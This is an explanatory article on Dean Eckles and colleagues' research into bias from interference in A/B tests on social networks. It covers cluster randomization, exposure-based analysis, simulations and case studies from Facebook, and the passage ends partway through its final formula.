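# Dean Eckles on experiments in networks and bias from interference

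## Why does a standard A/B test mislead when users affect one another?

Online platforms usually decide whether to adopt a change by running an A/B test, a randomized experiment in which some users get the new version (the treatment) and the rest keep the old one (the control). The analyst uses the difference between the two groups' average outcomes to predict what would happen if everyone got the change. This prediction is sound only if the treatment given to one user doesn't affect other users' outcomes. On a social network it does, and statisticians call this interference.

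Dean Eckles is a professor of marketing at the MIT Sloan School of Management and a former Facebook scientist who worked on News Feed, advertising and tools for randomized experiments, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's profile *Dean Eckles*. He wrote his best-known paper on interference, *Design and Analysis of Experiments in Networks* (2017), with Brian Karrer of Facebook and Johan Ugander of Stanford, and disclosed in it a significant financial interest in Facebook and continuing contract work for the company. Much earlier work had derived unbiased estimates by assuming strict limits on who can affect whom. The three authors doubted that such limits hold in a social network, so they aimed only to reduce the error.

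### What the test is supposed to measure

The standard language here is that of potential outcomes: for each user, imagine the outcome that would follow under every possible assignment of treatments. Let $Z$ be the list of all $N$ users' assignments, with 1 for treatment and 0 for control, and let $Y_i(Z=z)$ be the outcome of user $i$ when the whole list is $z$. The quantity a platform wants before a launch is the global average treatment effect, or global ATE:

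$$\tau(\mathbf{1},\mathbf{0})=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}E\left[Y_i(Z=\mathbf{1})-Y_i(Z=\mathbf{0})\right]$$

The bold $\mathbf{1}$ is the list in which everyone gets the treatment, and the bold $\mathbf{0}$ is the list in which no one does. An earlier version of the paper with the same title (Eckles, Karrer and Ugander, 2014) gives the example of a campaign to get people to vote. The campaigner wants to know turnout if everyone sees the message minus turnout if no one does.

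Each user's outcome in this formula depends on the entire list. With 20 users there are more than a million possible lists, so each user has more than a million potential outcomes. Researchers usually assume no interference, which means that each unit responds only to its own treatment. (This is one part of the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA.) Each user then has only two potential outcomes. Nobody can observe both for the same person, but with random assignment, the treated half of the users can represent the whole population under treatment, and the other half can represent it under control.

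With interference, neither half of an A/B test shows what would happen if everyone were treated or everyone were in control. The treated half shows only how treated people behave when half of the people around them are in control. In the tutorial slides *Statistical and causal inference in social networks*, Eckles (2015) called this the "Fundamental problem of causal inference (but worse)", because a connected network can take only one assignment at a time and the analyst therefore sees only one set of outcomes. Eckles's ideal experiment would assign whole pieces of a network to treatment or control, but this requires many unconnected pieces, and a large social network is mostly a single connected piece.

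Switching the whole platform back and forth between versions doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the two versions then run at different times. Li, Wang and Wang (2025) point out in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* that a recommendation made under one version can lead to a purchase under the next, and that demand changes over time anyway, as umbrella sales do with the weather.

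### A worked example

Suppose a user's outcome, say the number of posts per week, rises by 2 if that user gets the treatment and by 3 times the share of the user's friends who get it. With $a_i$ for the user's baseline, $z_i$ for the user's own treatment and $s_i$ for the treated share of friends,

$$Y_i=a_i+2z_i+3s_i$$

If everyone gets the treatment, every user gains 2 + 3 = 5. If no one does, every user stays at baseline, so the global ATE is 5.

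An ordinary A/B test uses independent assignment, which means a separate coin flip for each user. About half of each user's friends are therefore treated, whether the user is in treatment or control. Treated users average 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 above baseline and control users average 1.5, so the difference in means is 2.

The test measures the effect of a user's own treatment but completely misses the spillover (the effect of one user's treatment on another user's outcome). The spillover raises both averages by the same amount, so the subtraction removes it. More users would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. A different split wouldn't help either. With 90% of users in treatment, the two averages are 4.7 and 2.7, and the difference is still 2.

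Eckles and colleagues give the general form. Let $B_{ij}$ be the effect of user $j$'s treatment on user $i$'s outcome, and suppose these effects simply add up. Then

$$\text{global ATE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}B_{ij},\qquad \text{difference in means, on average}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}B_{ii}$$

With $N$ users, a standard A/B test includes the $N$ effects of users' treatments on their own outcomes but leaves out all the effects on other users, which can number nearly $N^2$. Even if each omitted effect is tiny, their sum can be large.

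Spillovers of this size need not come from any one strong influence, because behaviour compounds. Take a simple model from the same paper, in which users respond to what their friends did in the previous period. Let the treatment add 2 directly, and let a user's outcome also rise by 0.6 for every unit by which the friends' average rose. If everyone gets the treatment, the effect is 2 in the first period, 3.2 in the second, 3.92 in the third, and it climbs towards 5. By the third period a user's outcome already depends on the treatments of friends of friends. The difference in means from independent assignment would meanwhile stay only a little above 2 for users with many friends. (It rises at all because some of a user's own effect travels out to friends and back.)

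### The bias can run either way

When all the $B_{ij}$ are zero or positive, the difference in means can only be too low, so an analyst who is confident of that condition can treat it as a lower bound. The bound no longer holds when users compete. Karrer, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Network experimentation at scale*, describe a food-delivery marketplace testing a change that makes customers order faster. The treated customers take drivers who would otherwise have served the control group. This makes the control group's outcomes worse, so the difference in means overstates the effect of a launch.

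Suppose the drivers can manage 1,000 deliveries a night, and two equal groups of customers would normally get 500 each. During the test, the treated group gets 550 and the control group 450, so the test shows a gain of 22%. But if every customer got the change, there would still be 1,000 deliveries, so the true effect on deliveries would be zero. The true effect can even have the opposite sign from the estimate. If the own-treatment effect is +2 and the spillover is −3, the test shows +2 when the global ATE is −1.

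A ranking change can produce this upward bias too. Karrer and colleagues report on a Facebook team that moved job listings with few applications higher up the page and counted applications to jobs that had none yet. Once a treated user had applied to such a job, a control user's application to it no longer counted, although some control users would have applied regardless. The user-level test estimated an increase of 71.8%. When the team assigned whole commuting zones to one version or the other, the estimate was 49.7%.

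So to correct for interference, an analyst needs to know something about how users affect one another in the particular experiment. Knowing only that interference exists doesn't justify raising the estimate.

### How a ranking change reaches the control group

Feeds almost inevitably create interference, because one user's feed consists of what other users did. MIT News' *Advancing social studies at MIT Sloan* quotes Eckles on the questions he encountered as a Facebook intern around 2010: "If you show people more photos, they post more photos themselves." Their friends then see those photos, whichever version of the ranking they have.

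Treatment can also affect control viewers through a longer chain that includes the people who post. Suppose a new ranking shows treated viewers more posts from close friends, and the viewers comment more. Some of the posters who receive more comments then post more often, and their new posts are available to all their followers, including viewers in the control group. Karrer and colleagues described the same chain for a test of a new reply button on Facebook Stories, in which viewers' replies affect how much creators post, and so what viewers can later reply to. Earlier user-level tests of that button had found no effect on creators, as expected, because every creator was getting replies from a mixture of treated and control viewers. As with the 3-times-the-share term, the mixture is about the same for everyone, so it cancels in the comparison.

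Users can also affect one another without being friends, because ranking models learn from what users click and watch. In most tests, the models in both arms learn from one shared pool of data. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, named the resulting error symbiosis bias. In the simplest case of their model, data from a given algorithm is equally useful to both arms. The standard test then misses the benefit of an algorithm that produces better training data, because the other algorithm trains on that data too.

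Brennan and colleagues' field evidence comes from a test on a large commercial recommender system. The treatment boosted recently published content in a quarter of the traffic. Whole countries were assigned to one arm or the other, which keeps most friendships inside one arm. During the test, engagement with recent content was higher in control countries whose users had previously engaged with much the same content as users in treated countries. Treated countries showed almost no such pattern. This is what one would expect if data from treated countries were affecting the ranking in control countries. However, the result is a before-and-after correlation across countries, and Brennan and colleagues say it is not fully rigorous evidence.

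How much this matters for a decision depends on the learning algorithm. Li and colleagues studied it with bandit algorithms, which choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and must balance exploring new options against exploiting the one that looks best. A purely greedy algorithm never explores, so on its own it can settle permanently on a poor option, and its losses grow in proportion to time. When it shares data with an algorithm that does explore, it learns which option is best without exploring, and its losses stay bounded. The A/B test then ranks the greedy algorithm first, and a company that launched it to everyone would remove the exploration that had made it perform well. If the worse algorithm's fault is that it explores too much, the test still picks the right winner. These are proofs about simple algorithms, and a production feed ranker is much more complicated, but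 they establish that sharing data can reverse the sign of an estimate as well as shrink it. Li and colleagues also suggest a warning sign, which is that overall performance falls as the apparent winner gets more of the traffic.

### Do these peer effects exist in practice?

The chain through posters works only if receiving more comments changes what people do. This would be a peer effect, an effect of one person's behaviour on another's. Correlations can't show whether it happens, since active people both receive and give more feedback. Eckles, Kizilcec and Bakshy (2016), in *Estimating peer effects in networks with peer encouragement designs*, settled the question for Facebook with an experiment that changed the behaviour of the people giving feedback.

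The experiment ran for three weeks in September and October 2012. It randomly assigned 48.9 million users, called egos, to one of six conditions that determined how their posts looked to their friends, about 905 million people in all. One factor was whether the comment box was already open under a post that had no feedback yet (always, sometimes or never). The other was whether existing comments were visible or folded into a count. The same viewer could see one friend's posts with an open box and another friend's without. Because the condition was assigned by poster and not by viewer, the feedback that posters received differed across conditions, a difference that an ordinary viewer-level test does not produce.

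The nudges were small, and they raised the feedback that egos received by between 0.2% and 1.3%. The egos saw no change in their own interface. The authors could therefore assume that any change in the egos' behaviour came from the extra feedback, and divide the one change by the other. Scaled up to a 10% increase in feedback received, the estimates were:

| Behaviour of the person receiving 10% more feedback | Estimated increase |
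|---|---|
| New posts | 0.7% |
| Likes given to others | 1.1% |
| Comments given to others | 1.1% |
| Comments on own posts | 9.6% |
| Likes of comments on own posts | 10.5% |

The last two rows mostly reflect people answering their commenters. The first three matter for interference because those are the behaviors that reach other people's feeds. For those three, a conventional analysis of the same users that did not use the randomization gave estimates 317% to 498% larger than the experimental ones.

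I am fairly confident that these effects exist, but less confident in the exact figures. The 10% is extrapolated from changes of about 1% or less on Facebook in 2012. All three authors worked for Facebook while doing the research, and Eckles and Bakshy had significant financial interests in the company. The main analysis also has to assume that egos don't interfere with one another, which the authors expected to be false in a network where the egos are each other's friends. When they allowed for substantial interference from friends, the effect on posting remained significant, although it was statistically the weakest of the five.

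The figures also allow a rough estimate of the size of this effect. Suppose a change gave everyone 10% more feedback. Users would respond by giving 1.1% more, others would receive that and respond in turn, and the total increase would reach about 11.2%. The loop adds roughly an eighth to the original increase, far less than the gap between 2 and 5 in the invented example. This estimate omits the feedback that the extra posts would attract and any effect of the ranking model learning from the new activity.

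## How do clustered assignment and neighbour-based analysis reduce the bias?

An unbiased estimate of the global ATE requires an assumption about who affects whom. Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, set out a general method. The analyst first chooses an exposure model, an assumption about which features of everyone's treatments matter for a given user. In one of their examples, the only features that matter are whether the user gets the treatment and whether at least one friend does. Each user then has four potential outcomes, however large the network is. Because the experimenter designed the randomization, they can calculate each user's probability of ending up in each of the four situations. Dividing each user's observed outcome by the probability of the situation that user ended up in corrects for users' unequal chances, and the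 resulting averages are unbiased if the exposure model is correct.

Ugander, Karrer and colleagues (2013) applied the idea to the global ATE in *Graph Cluster Randomization*. They needed to assume only which situations are equivalent, for a given user, to a launch for everyone. Under the simplest condition, the user and all of the user's friends get the treatment. A looser condition requires only that the user and a certain share of the friends get it.

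Eckles and colleagues object that the usual reason for expecting interference is also a reason to doubt these models. Aronow and Samii leave the choice of model to the analyst's "substantive judgment". But analysts mostly believe that people in social networks respond to what their friends do, and such responses spread from friend to friend, as in the previous section's model of compounding behaviour. After $t$ steps, a user's outcome can depend on the treatment of anyone up to $t-1$ links away, which in a connected network soon includes nearly everyone.

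Ugander and colleagues had presented their conditions as useful abstractions, noted that a wrong condition introduces bias, and left the study of that bias to later work. Karrer and Ugander then studied it with Eckles. A slide from their talk *Design and Analysis for Experiments in Networks* (Ugander, Eckles and Karrer, 2014) gives their conclusion: "Unbiased ATE estimation unlikely for network experiments". They kept the earlier methods but dropped the assumption that justified them, and asked when the methods still reduce bias.

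How much a wrong exposure model matters depends on what the analyst is trying to predict. Loomba and Eckles (2026), in *Off-policy causal estimation in networks*, derived the bias for experiments with independent assignment. If the experiment treats a share $p$ of users and the analyst wants to predict outcomes when a share $q$ gets the treatment, an effect that the model leaves out enters the bias multiplied by

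$$\left(\frac{|q-p|}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\right)^{r}$$

where $r$ is the number of users whose treatments jointly produce the effect. Going from 50% to 60% treated, the factor is 0.2 for the effect of a single friend and 0.04 for an effect that needs two friends at once. Going from 50% to 100%, it is 1 in both cases. So an exposure model that is good enough for predicting a small expansion can still fail badly at predicting a full launch.

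### Assigning whole clusters

Graph cluster randomization changes how the experiment assigns users. The experimenter divides the network into clusters of closely connected users and randomly assigns each whole cluster to treatment or control. Most treated users then have mostly treated friends, and most control users have mostly control friends. This brings the two groups closer to the situations that the global ATE compares, in which everyone is treated or everyone is in control.

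Ugander and colleagues introduced the design in 2013 to make their unbiased estimator usable, rather than to reduce bias. Under independent assignment with even odds, a user with 10 friends has a 1 in 2,048 chance of getting the treatment together with all 10. Almost no users meet that condition, and the few who do get enormous weights. If the user and the 10 friends lie in only three clusters, the chance is 1 in 8. *Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (2026) confirms that what matters is the number of clusters touching a user's neighbourhood. Clustering therefore solves this problem only if the clusters follow the network through which interference spreads.

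Both papers build the clusters with an epsilon-net, a set of well-spaced users who serve as cluster centres. With epsilon set to 3, the procedure is:

1. Pick any user as a centre, and mark that user and everyone within two links.
2. Pick any unmarked user as the next centre, and mark everyone within two links of that user as well.
3. Repeat until nobody is unmarked. The centres are now at least three links apart.
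4. Put every user in the cluster of the nearest centre, breaking ties by a fixed rule.

In a ring of 12 users, each user is friends with the user on either side. Starting with user 1 and always choosing the lowest-numbered unmarked user as the next centre gives centres 1, 4, 7 and 10, and clusters {12, 1, 2}, {3, 4, 5}, {6, 7, 8} and {9, 10, 11}. Each centre has both friends inside its cluster, and the other two members each have one friend inside and one outside. On average, two-thirds of a user's friends are in the same cluster as the user.

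Clusters can also be schools, villages or groups found by community-detection software. Eckles and colleagues caution that many such programs can't distinguish small communities and so produce large clusters. Larger clusters generally remove more bias, but they leave fewer clusters to randomize, which makes the estimate noisier.

### Why clustering reduces the bias

Theorem 2.1 in the 2017 paper covers outcomes that are linear in everyone's treatments:

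$$E[Y_i(z)]=a_i+\sum_{j}B_{ij}z_j,\qquad B_{ij}\ge 0$$

As before, $B_{ij}$ is the effect of user $j$'s treatment on user $i$. The theorem is that, however the network is divided into clusters, the difference in means is no more biased under graph cluster randomization than under independent assignment with the same treatment probability.

The proof places a new sum between the two sums from the previous section. Here, $C(i)$ is the cluster that contains user $i$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

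$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{global ATE}&=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_j B_{ij}\\
\text{clustered assignment}&=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_j B_{ij}\,\mathbf{1}[C(i)=C(j)]\\
\text{independent assignment}&=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i B_{ii}
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line holds because members of a cluster always share a condition, so the difference between treated and control users includes the effects from fellow cluster members. Other clusters are assigned by separate coin flips, so their effects are the same on average in both groups and cancel. The first sum contains every term in the second, which contains every term in the third. Since no term is negative, the clustered estimate lies between the independent one and the truth.

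In the running example, a user's own treatment adds 2, having treated friends adds 3 times the treated share of friends, and the global ATE is 5. Suppose 80% of each user's friends are in the user's own cluster. A treated user then has on average 90% treated friends (the 80%, plus half of the other 20%), and a control user has 10%. The treated group averages 2 + 2.7 = 4.7 above baseline and the control group 0.3, so the difference is 2 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.4. With independent assignment it was 2. In the ring, where the share of friends in the same cluster is two-thirds, it would be 4.

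The clustered estimate is thus still a lower bound on average, but a tighter one: 4.4 instead of 2, before allowing for chance error.

The theorem puts no limit on how far spillovers travel, so it applies to the kind of process that undermines exposure models. But clusters capture distant effects less well. In the model from the previous section in which the treatment adds 2 and users pass on 0.6 of any rise in their friends' average, the global ATE also approaches 5. If 80% of a user's friends are in the same cluster, only about 64% of friends of friends are, and about 51% at the next step (assuming paths that leave a cluster rarely lead back). The clustered estimate then approaches 2/(1 − 0.6 × 0.8), or about 3.85. Two processes with the same true effect and the same clusters can therefore give different estimates, here 4.4 and 3.85, so an analyst who knows only the share of friendships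 inside clusters can't tell how much bias remains.

Clustered assignment can produce no more bias than independent assignment and still produce almost exactly as much. Suppose the experimenter divides a million users into random groups of 100. Each user shares a group with about 0.01% of their friends, and the estimate rises from 2 to 2.0003. Among $N$ users there are nearly $N^2$ effects of one user on another, but the number within clusters of a fixed size grows only in proportion to $N$. The clusters therefore have to contain the large effects to reduce the bias much. Eckles and colleagues suggest clustering on the network where the relevant interactions probably happen, and they note that practitioners often delete irrelevant links first.

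The guarantee for every clustering also depends on assigning each cluster by a separate coin flip. If the experimenter instead puts exactly half of the clusters in treatment, a treated user's friends in other clusters are slightly more likely to be in control. With 10 equal clusters, the 4.4 becomes 4.33. If there are few clusters and most interactions are between them, this design can produce more bias than independent assignment.

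This bias reduction is specific to estimates of the global ATE. Clustering works by correlating the treatments of friends and of friends of friends, which makes their effects harder to separate. *Higher-order Spillover Effects Under Partial Interference* (2026) shows this with a two-stage design that varies the treatment probability across groups. A regression that counted only direct neighbours attributed to them part of the effect of second-order neighbours. *Estimating Treatment and Spillover Effects with the Ego-Cluster Experimental Design* (2026) likewise describes clustering as commonly used to estimate the global effect, but usually making spillovers hard to estimate.

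### Comparing only users whose friends share their condition

The analyst can also reduce bias after the experiment by leaving out users whose friends' assignments are far from what they would be under either a full launch or no launch. Eckles and colleagues keep a treated user only if at least three-quarters of the user's friends are also in treatment, and a control user only if at least three-quarters are in control. This rule comes from exposure models that they consider unrealistic, but using it only to select users doesn't require assuming that the remaining friends have no effect.

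The table shows several rules applied to the running example, for users with 10 friends each. In the clustered columns, 8 friends are in the user's own cluster and the other 2 are in separate clusters. For 10 friends, the three-quarters rule requires at least 8.

| Friends who must share the user's condition | Independent: users kept | Independent: estimate | Clustered: users kept | Clustered: estimate |
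|---|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 100% | 2.0 | 100% | 4.4 |
| At least 8 of 10 | 5.5% | 3.9 | 100% | 4.4 |
| At least 9 of 10 | 1.1% | 4.5 | 75% | 4.6 |
| All 10 | 0.1% | 5.0 | 25% | 5.0 |

Stricter rules bring the estimate closer to the truth but discard most of the data, especially under independent assignment. The last row reaches 5 only because spillovers in this example stop at direct friends. In the model where behaviour passes from friend to friend, requiring all 10 friends to match under independent assignment would give only a little over 3.2, because the friends' own friends would still be a mixture of treated and untreated people.

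Loomba and Eckles (2025), in *Policy relevance of causal quantities in networks*, show that when the exposure model behind such a comparison is wrong, the comparison generally still measures an average of real effects on individual users, although it can be hard to say what causes them.

The rule also changes who is in the sample. Under independent assignment, a user with 10 friends has a 5.5% chance of passing the three-quarters rule, while a user with 40 friends has a chance of about 0.11%. Users with few friends will dominate the comparison, and if they respond differently from users with many, the estimate will be wrong for the whole population. In Aronow and Samii's simulated experiments on friendship networks from American schools, ignoring the unequal chances overstated one spillover effect of roughly 0.5 by 0.42. Weighted estimates showed no noticeable bias.

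The usual correction gives each qualifying user a weight of $1/\pi_i$, where $\pi_i$ is that user's probability of qualifying. Eckles and colleagues use the Hajek version, which estimates the average outcome under full treatment as

$$\hat\mu(1)=\frac{\sum_{i\in Q}Y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_{i\in Q}1/\pi_i}$$

where $Q$ is the set of treated users who qualify. The analyst does the same for control users and subtracts. The simpler Horvitz–Thompson version divides by the total number of users $N$ instead of by the sum of the weights. It is exactly unbiased for the average it targets, but it swings widely when a few heavily weighted users happen to qualify. In the example above, one user with 40 friends counts as much as 49 users with 10. Dividing by the actual sum of the weights dampens those swings at the price of a small bias.

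### When a stricter rule helps, and when it backfires

Theorem 2.3 shows that a stricter rule of this kind never has more bias than a looser one if the experiment uses independent assignment and each user's outcome can only rise, or can only fall, as more people get the treatment. Outcomes needn't be linear, and spillovers can again come from anywhere in the network.

Suppose treating more people can never lower anyone's outcome, and consider a treated user with six treated friends. Under independent assignment, every set of six friends is equally likely to be the treated set. Treating one more friend, picked at random, can't lower the user's outcome, and it makes every set of seven equally likely. So users with seven treated friends have an average outcome at least as high as they would with six. A looser rule includes cases with fewer treated friends, which can lower the treated average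 but not raise it, moving it away from its value under a full launch. In the control group, a looser rule includes cases with more treated friends, which can raise the average but not lower it, so the estimate is again a lower bound.

With clusters, some sets of treated friends are much more likely than others, and the argument fails. Eckles and colleagues give a counterexample. A user has 12 friends, none of them in the user's own cluster. Ten are in one cluster, and the other two are in two different clusters. One of those two, Alice, is the only friend who affects the user's outcome, which is 1 if the user and Alice both get the treatment and 0 otherwise. The true effect of a full launch on this user is therefore 1.

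Given that the user is in treatment, three coins decide what happens to the friends, with eight equally likely results:

- If the rule requires at least two treated friends, five results qualify. Four are those in which the cluster of 10 gets the treatment, and Alice is treated in two of them. In the fifth, only the two single friends get the treatment, so Alice is treated there too. The average outcome is 3/5 = 0.6.
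- If the rule requires at least three, the fifth result no longer qualifies. Alice is treated in two of the remaining four, and the average is 0.5.

The stricter rule increases the bias from 0.4 to 0.5, the same as with no rule. This happens because the big cluster can satisfy either rule by itself, even though its members have no effect on this user. Eckles and colleagues call the case somewhat extreme and propose counting matching clusters instead of matching friends. With that change, the theorem also holds for clustered experiments.

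### What the theorems leave out

Both theorems restrict the direction of spillovers. If every spillover is negative, the comparison of sums still works, but the clustered estimate becomes an upper bound. With an own effect of +2 and a spillover of −3 from friends, the clustered estimate is −0.4 and the true effect is −1. If spillovers have mixed signs, clustering can increase the bias. Suppose the own effect is still +2 and treated friends add up to 3, but competition for attention across the platform subtracts up to 3 as the treated share of all users rises. The global ATE is then 2. Independent assignment gives the right answer only because it misses both spillovers, which cancel out. Clustering captures most of the positive spillover and almost none of the negative one, so it gives 4.4. This is a realistic concern for feeds, where friends encourage one another to post but all posts compete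 for limited viewing time.

Outcomes may also not move in a single direction. Eckles and colleagues mention customers who buy less when their friends receive inconsistent offers than when everyone receives the same one.

The theorems also don't provide confidence intervals. They concern the average over many hypothetical repetitions of the experiment, and a clustered design whose estimates average 4.4 could easily produce 6 in a single run, which is above the true value of 5. Aronow and Samii do derive intervals, but these require that each user's exposure depends on a limited number of others and that the exposure model is correct. Without these assumptions, the analyst can still test whether the treatment had any effect on anyone by holding the outcomes fixed, redrawing the cluster coin flips many times on a computer, and checking how often a difference as large as the observed one appears.

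Eckles and colleagues assume that the network stays fixed during the experiment. A test of friend recommendations violates this assumption because the treatment creates new links, some of them between clusters. Friendships also change without such a treatment, so clusters drawn at the start of a long test gradually stop matching them. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) still lists redrawing clusters during long experiments as future work.

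## How much do these methods help in simulations and on real platforms?

Clustering reduces bias, but it also leaves the experimenter with fewer independent coin flips, so the estimate varies more from one run of the experiment to the next. The usual way to combine the two is the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the truth:

$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}$$

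In the running example, clusters containing 80% of each user's friends cut the bias from 3 to 0.6. Suppose the standard error without clustering is 0.5 (a variance of 0.25) and clustering doubles the variance. Clustering still improves the estimate greatly, as the first row of the table shows. In the second row, the peer effect is ten times weaker, so both biases shrink to a tenth while the noise stays the same, and clustering makes the estimate worse.

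| Case | RMSE, independent | RMSE, clustered |
|---|---|---|
| Friends add up to 3 | 3.04 | 0.93 |
| Friends add up to 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Friends add up to 0.3, with 100 times as many users | 0.30 | 0.09 |

With these numbers, clustering is worth using once the bias of the ordinary test exceeds about one standard error. Large platforms have more reason to use it because extra users reduce the noise but not the bias, as the last row shows.

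Cluster size matters in the same way. Karrer, Shi and Bhole (2021), in *Testing product changes with network effects*, describe the two extremes. A single cluster containing everyone captures all the interference but leaves no other cluster to compare it with, and clusters of one user each make the experiment an ordinary A/B test.

### The 2017 simulations

On a real platform nobody knows the true effect, so nobody can calculate the bias directly. Eckles and colleagues therefore simulated experiments, as well as cases in which everyone or no one got the treatment.

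Their networks had 1,000 users with about ten friends each. They came from a "small-world" model, which links users in a ring to their nearest neighbours and then redirects some of the links at random. When few links are redirected, a user's friends are mostly friends with one another, as in real social networks, but this becomes rare when all links are redirected.

Users then decided whether to do something, such as post, according to a probit model:

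$$Y^*_{i,t}=-1.5+\beta Z_i+\gamma\,\bar Y_{i,t-1}+U_{i,t}$$

Here $\bar Y_{i,t-1}$ is the share of user $i$'s friends who acted in the previous step, and $U_{i,t}$ is noise from a standard normal distribution. The user acts if $Y^*_{i,t}$ is above zero. Without treatment or active friends, about 7% of users act. The strongest direct effect tested, $\beta=1$, raises that to about 31% before any peer effect. The peer effect $\gamma$ also ranged from 0 to 1. Each simulation ran for three time steps, with 5,000 runs per setting. The probit curve isn't a straight line, so the clustering theorem from the previous section doesn't cover this model.

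Clustering still worked well when no more than 10% of links were redirected and both direct and peer effects were present, reducing the bias of the difference in means by 58% to 99%. In one such case, with 1% of links redirected and $\gamma=0.5$, RMSE fell by about 40%. In other settings, the extra noise cancelled or outweighed the reduction in bias, so RMSE stayed the same or rose. When the direct and peer effects were both strong, RMSE fell even in completely random networks.

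Neighbour-based analysis did much worse. The three-quarters rule from the previous section reduced bias a little further, but under independent assignment it increased RMSE by almost 400% for the two weaker peer effects shown. This is unsurprising, since only about 55 of the 1,000 users would qualify. Changing the experiment's design generally helped more than changing the analysis.

The second kind of network was a block model with ten communities and much more variation in how many friends users had. Clustering reduced bias by at least 20% whenever the treatment had a direct effect, but bias and RMSE improved less than in the best small-world cases. Even when 80% of friendships were inside communities, friends of the same person seldom knew each other, because each community had about 100 members, who were linked almost at random. So a high share of friendships inside communities doesn't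 guarantee the tight local groups that the clustering procedure needs.

Eckles and colleagues also simulated negative peer effects, where a user becomes less likely to act as more friends do, while keeping the direct effect positive. In 1,000 runs per setting, clustering again reduced bias, and it reduced RMSE when the negative peer effect was fairly strong. This is encouraging because the theorem doesn't cover such cases. But the negative effects passed between friends, so the clusters could capture them. The simulations didn't include competition among all users of a platform, which clusters of friends mostly miss.

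All of these simulations also favour clustering in that the experimenter knows exactly which network behaviour spreads along. In practice, experimenters build the clusters from friendships or past interactions, which only approximate that network.

### Facebook's system

Facebook made clustered experiments part of its regular testing tools. Karrer and colleagues described the system in a 2020 preprint, published at the data-mining conference KDD in 2021. By default, the system runs two tests of the same change side by side, assigning one part of the population by user and another by cluster.

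To reduce the added noise, the analysis uses regression adjustment, which corrects for differences that existed before the experiment:

$$\text{adjusted effect}=\text{raw effect}-\theta\times\text{pre-experiment difference}$$

Suppose the treated clusters already posted 0.4 more times per user per week than the control clusters, and that each extra post before the test predicts 0.9 extra posts during it. The analyst subtracts 0.36 from the difference measured during the test. The treatment can't have caused a difference that came before it, so the subtraction removes noise without removing the effect. In experiments on commuting zones, the adjustment could narrow confidence intervals by over 30%, about as much as doubling the number of zones would.

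Karrer and colleagues also found that clusters need not be the same size. On a network of about 2 billion nodes and 90 billion links, they compared Louvain, a community-detection algorithm that follows the natural groups in a network and produces very unequal clusters, with a method that repeatedly splits the network into equal parts. Louvain kept a much larger share of links inside clusters, and the smallest effect an experiment could detect was similar with both methods.

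Unequal cluster sizes can bias the estimate because one arm may get larger clusters by chance, but this bias hardly matters when there are many clusters. It shrinks in proportion to the number of clusters, while the noise shrinks only with the square root of that number. Going from 100 clusters to 10,000 therefore reduces the bias a hundredfold and the noise tenfold. The bias can still matter when a few enormous clusters hold a substantial part of all users.

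#### A new reply button

The first case study is the two-week Stories test mentioned earlier. The old design showed viewers a scrollable row of emojis, and the new one hid them behind a single thumb or heart. The Louvain algorithm grouped users by their past interactions on Stories, and about 40% of interactions were between users in the same cluster. The table gives the estimated effects with 95% confidence intervals.

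| Outcome | User-level test | Clustered test |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji replies sent | −23.6% ± 0.2 | −23.8% ± 0.7 |
| Text replies sent | +11.8% ± 0.2 | +11.1% ± 0.6 |
| Emoji replies received | +0.7% ± 2.4 | −6.4% ± 0.9 |
| Text replies received | −0.1% ± 0.3 | +2.0% ± 0.6 |
| Creators receiving any feedback | −0.2% ± 0.1 | −1.2% ± 0.2 |
| Daily active creators | −0.17% ± 0.07 | −0.25% ± 0.18 |

The two tests give nearly the same results for what viewers sent, because that depends mainly on what each viewer sees on their own screen. They give different results for what creators received, which the user-level test can't separate by condition.

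This experiment also allows a rare check against something close to the truth. Every reply sent is a reply received, so after a full launch the two counts should change by about the same percentage. In the clustered test, emoji replies sent fell by 23.8%, but those received fell by only 6.4%. The test therefore captured only about a quarter of the fall in emoji replies received and less than a fifth of the rise in text replies. It did far better than the user-level test, but most of the bias remained.

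The evidence that the new button discouraged creators from posting is weaker. Both estimates for daily active creators are negative, and the intervals overlap. (Karrer and colleagues call the user-level effects on creators not significant, although three of the intervals exclude zero.)

#### Job listings

The second case study is the job-listings test described earlier, which ran for 2.5 weeks. The estimated increase in applications to jobs that had none yet was 71.8% ± 5.1 in the user-level test and 49.7% ± 17.8 with commuting zones (95% confidence intervals), a statistically significant difference. If the second figure is about right, the user-level estimate was much too high, despite its narrow confidence interval.

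Assigning whole commuting zones also let the team measure effects on employers, which a user-level test can't do when treated and control users apply to the same jobs. The probability that a job received any application rose by 14.1% ± 11.2, and the probability that an employer posted another job rose by 17.0% ± 15.7. The direction of both effects is reasonably clear, but the second interval runs from about 1% to 33%. The world has fewer than 20,000 commuting zones, so even Facebook can't estimate such effects very precisely.

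Karrer and colleagues chose these two experiments as illustrations. They expect interference to be weak for many product changes, which then don't need a clustered test because user-level assignment has lower total error. The two experiments show that interference can be large on a real platform, but not how often it is.

### What a gap between two tests can reveal

If users don't affect one another, then whether their friends share their condition doesn't matter on average. Estimates from a user-level test and a clustered test should then differ only by chance, so a gap too large to be chance is evidence of interference.

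Pouget-Abadie, Saint-Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Testing for arbitrary interference on experimentation platforms*, developed this into a formal test. It needs no model of how users affect one another to control false alarms. Its ability to find interference, however, depends on the clusters. If a user's outcome rises by $\gamma$ times the treated share of friends, and a share $\rho$ of friends are in the user's own cluster, then with many users and clusters the expected gap is approximately

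$$\text{clustered estimate}-\text{user-level estimate}=\gamma\rho$$

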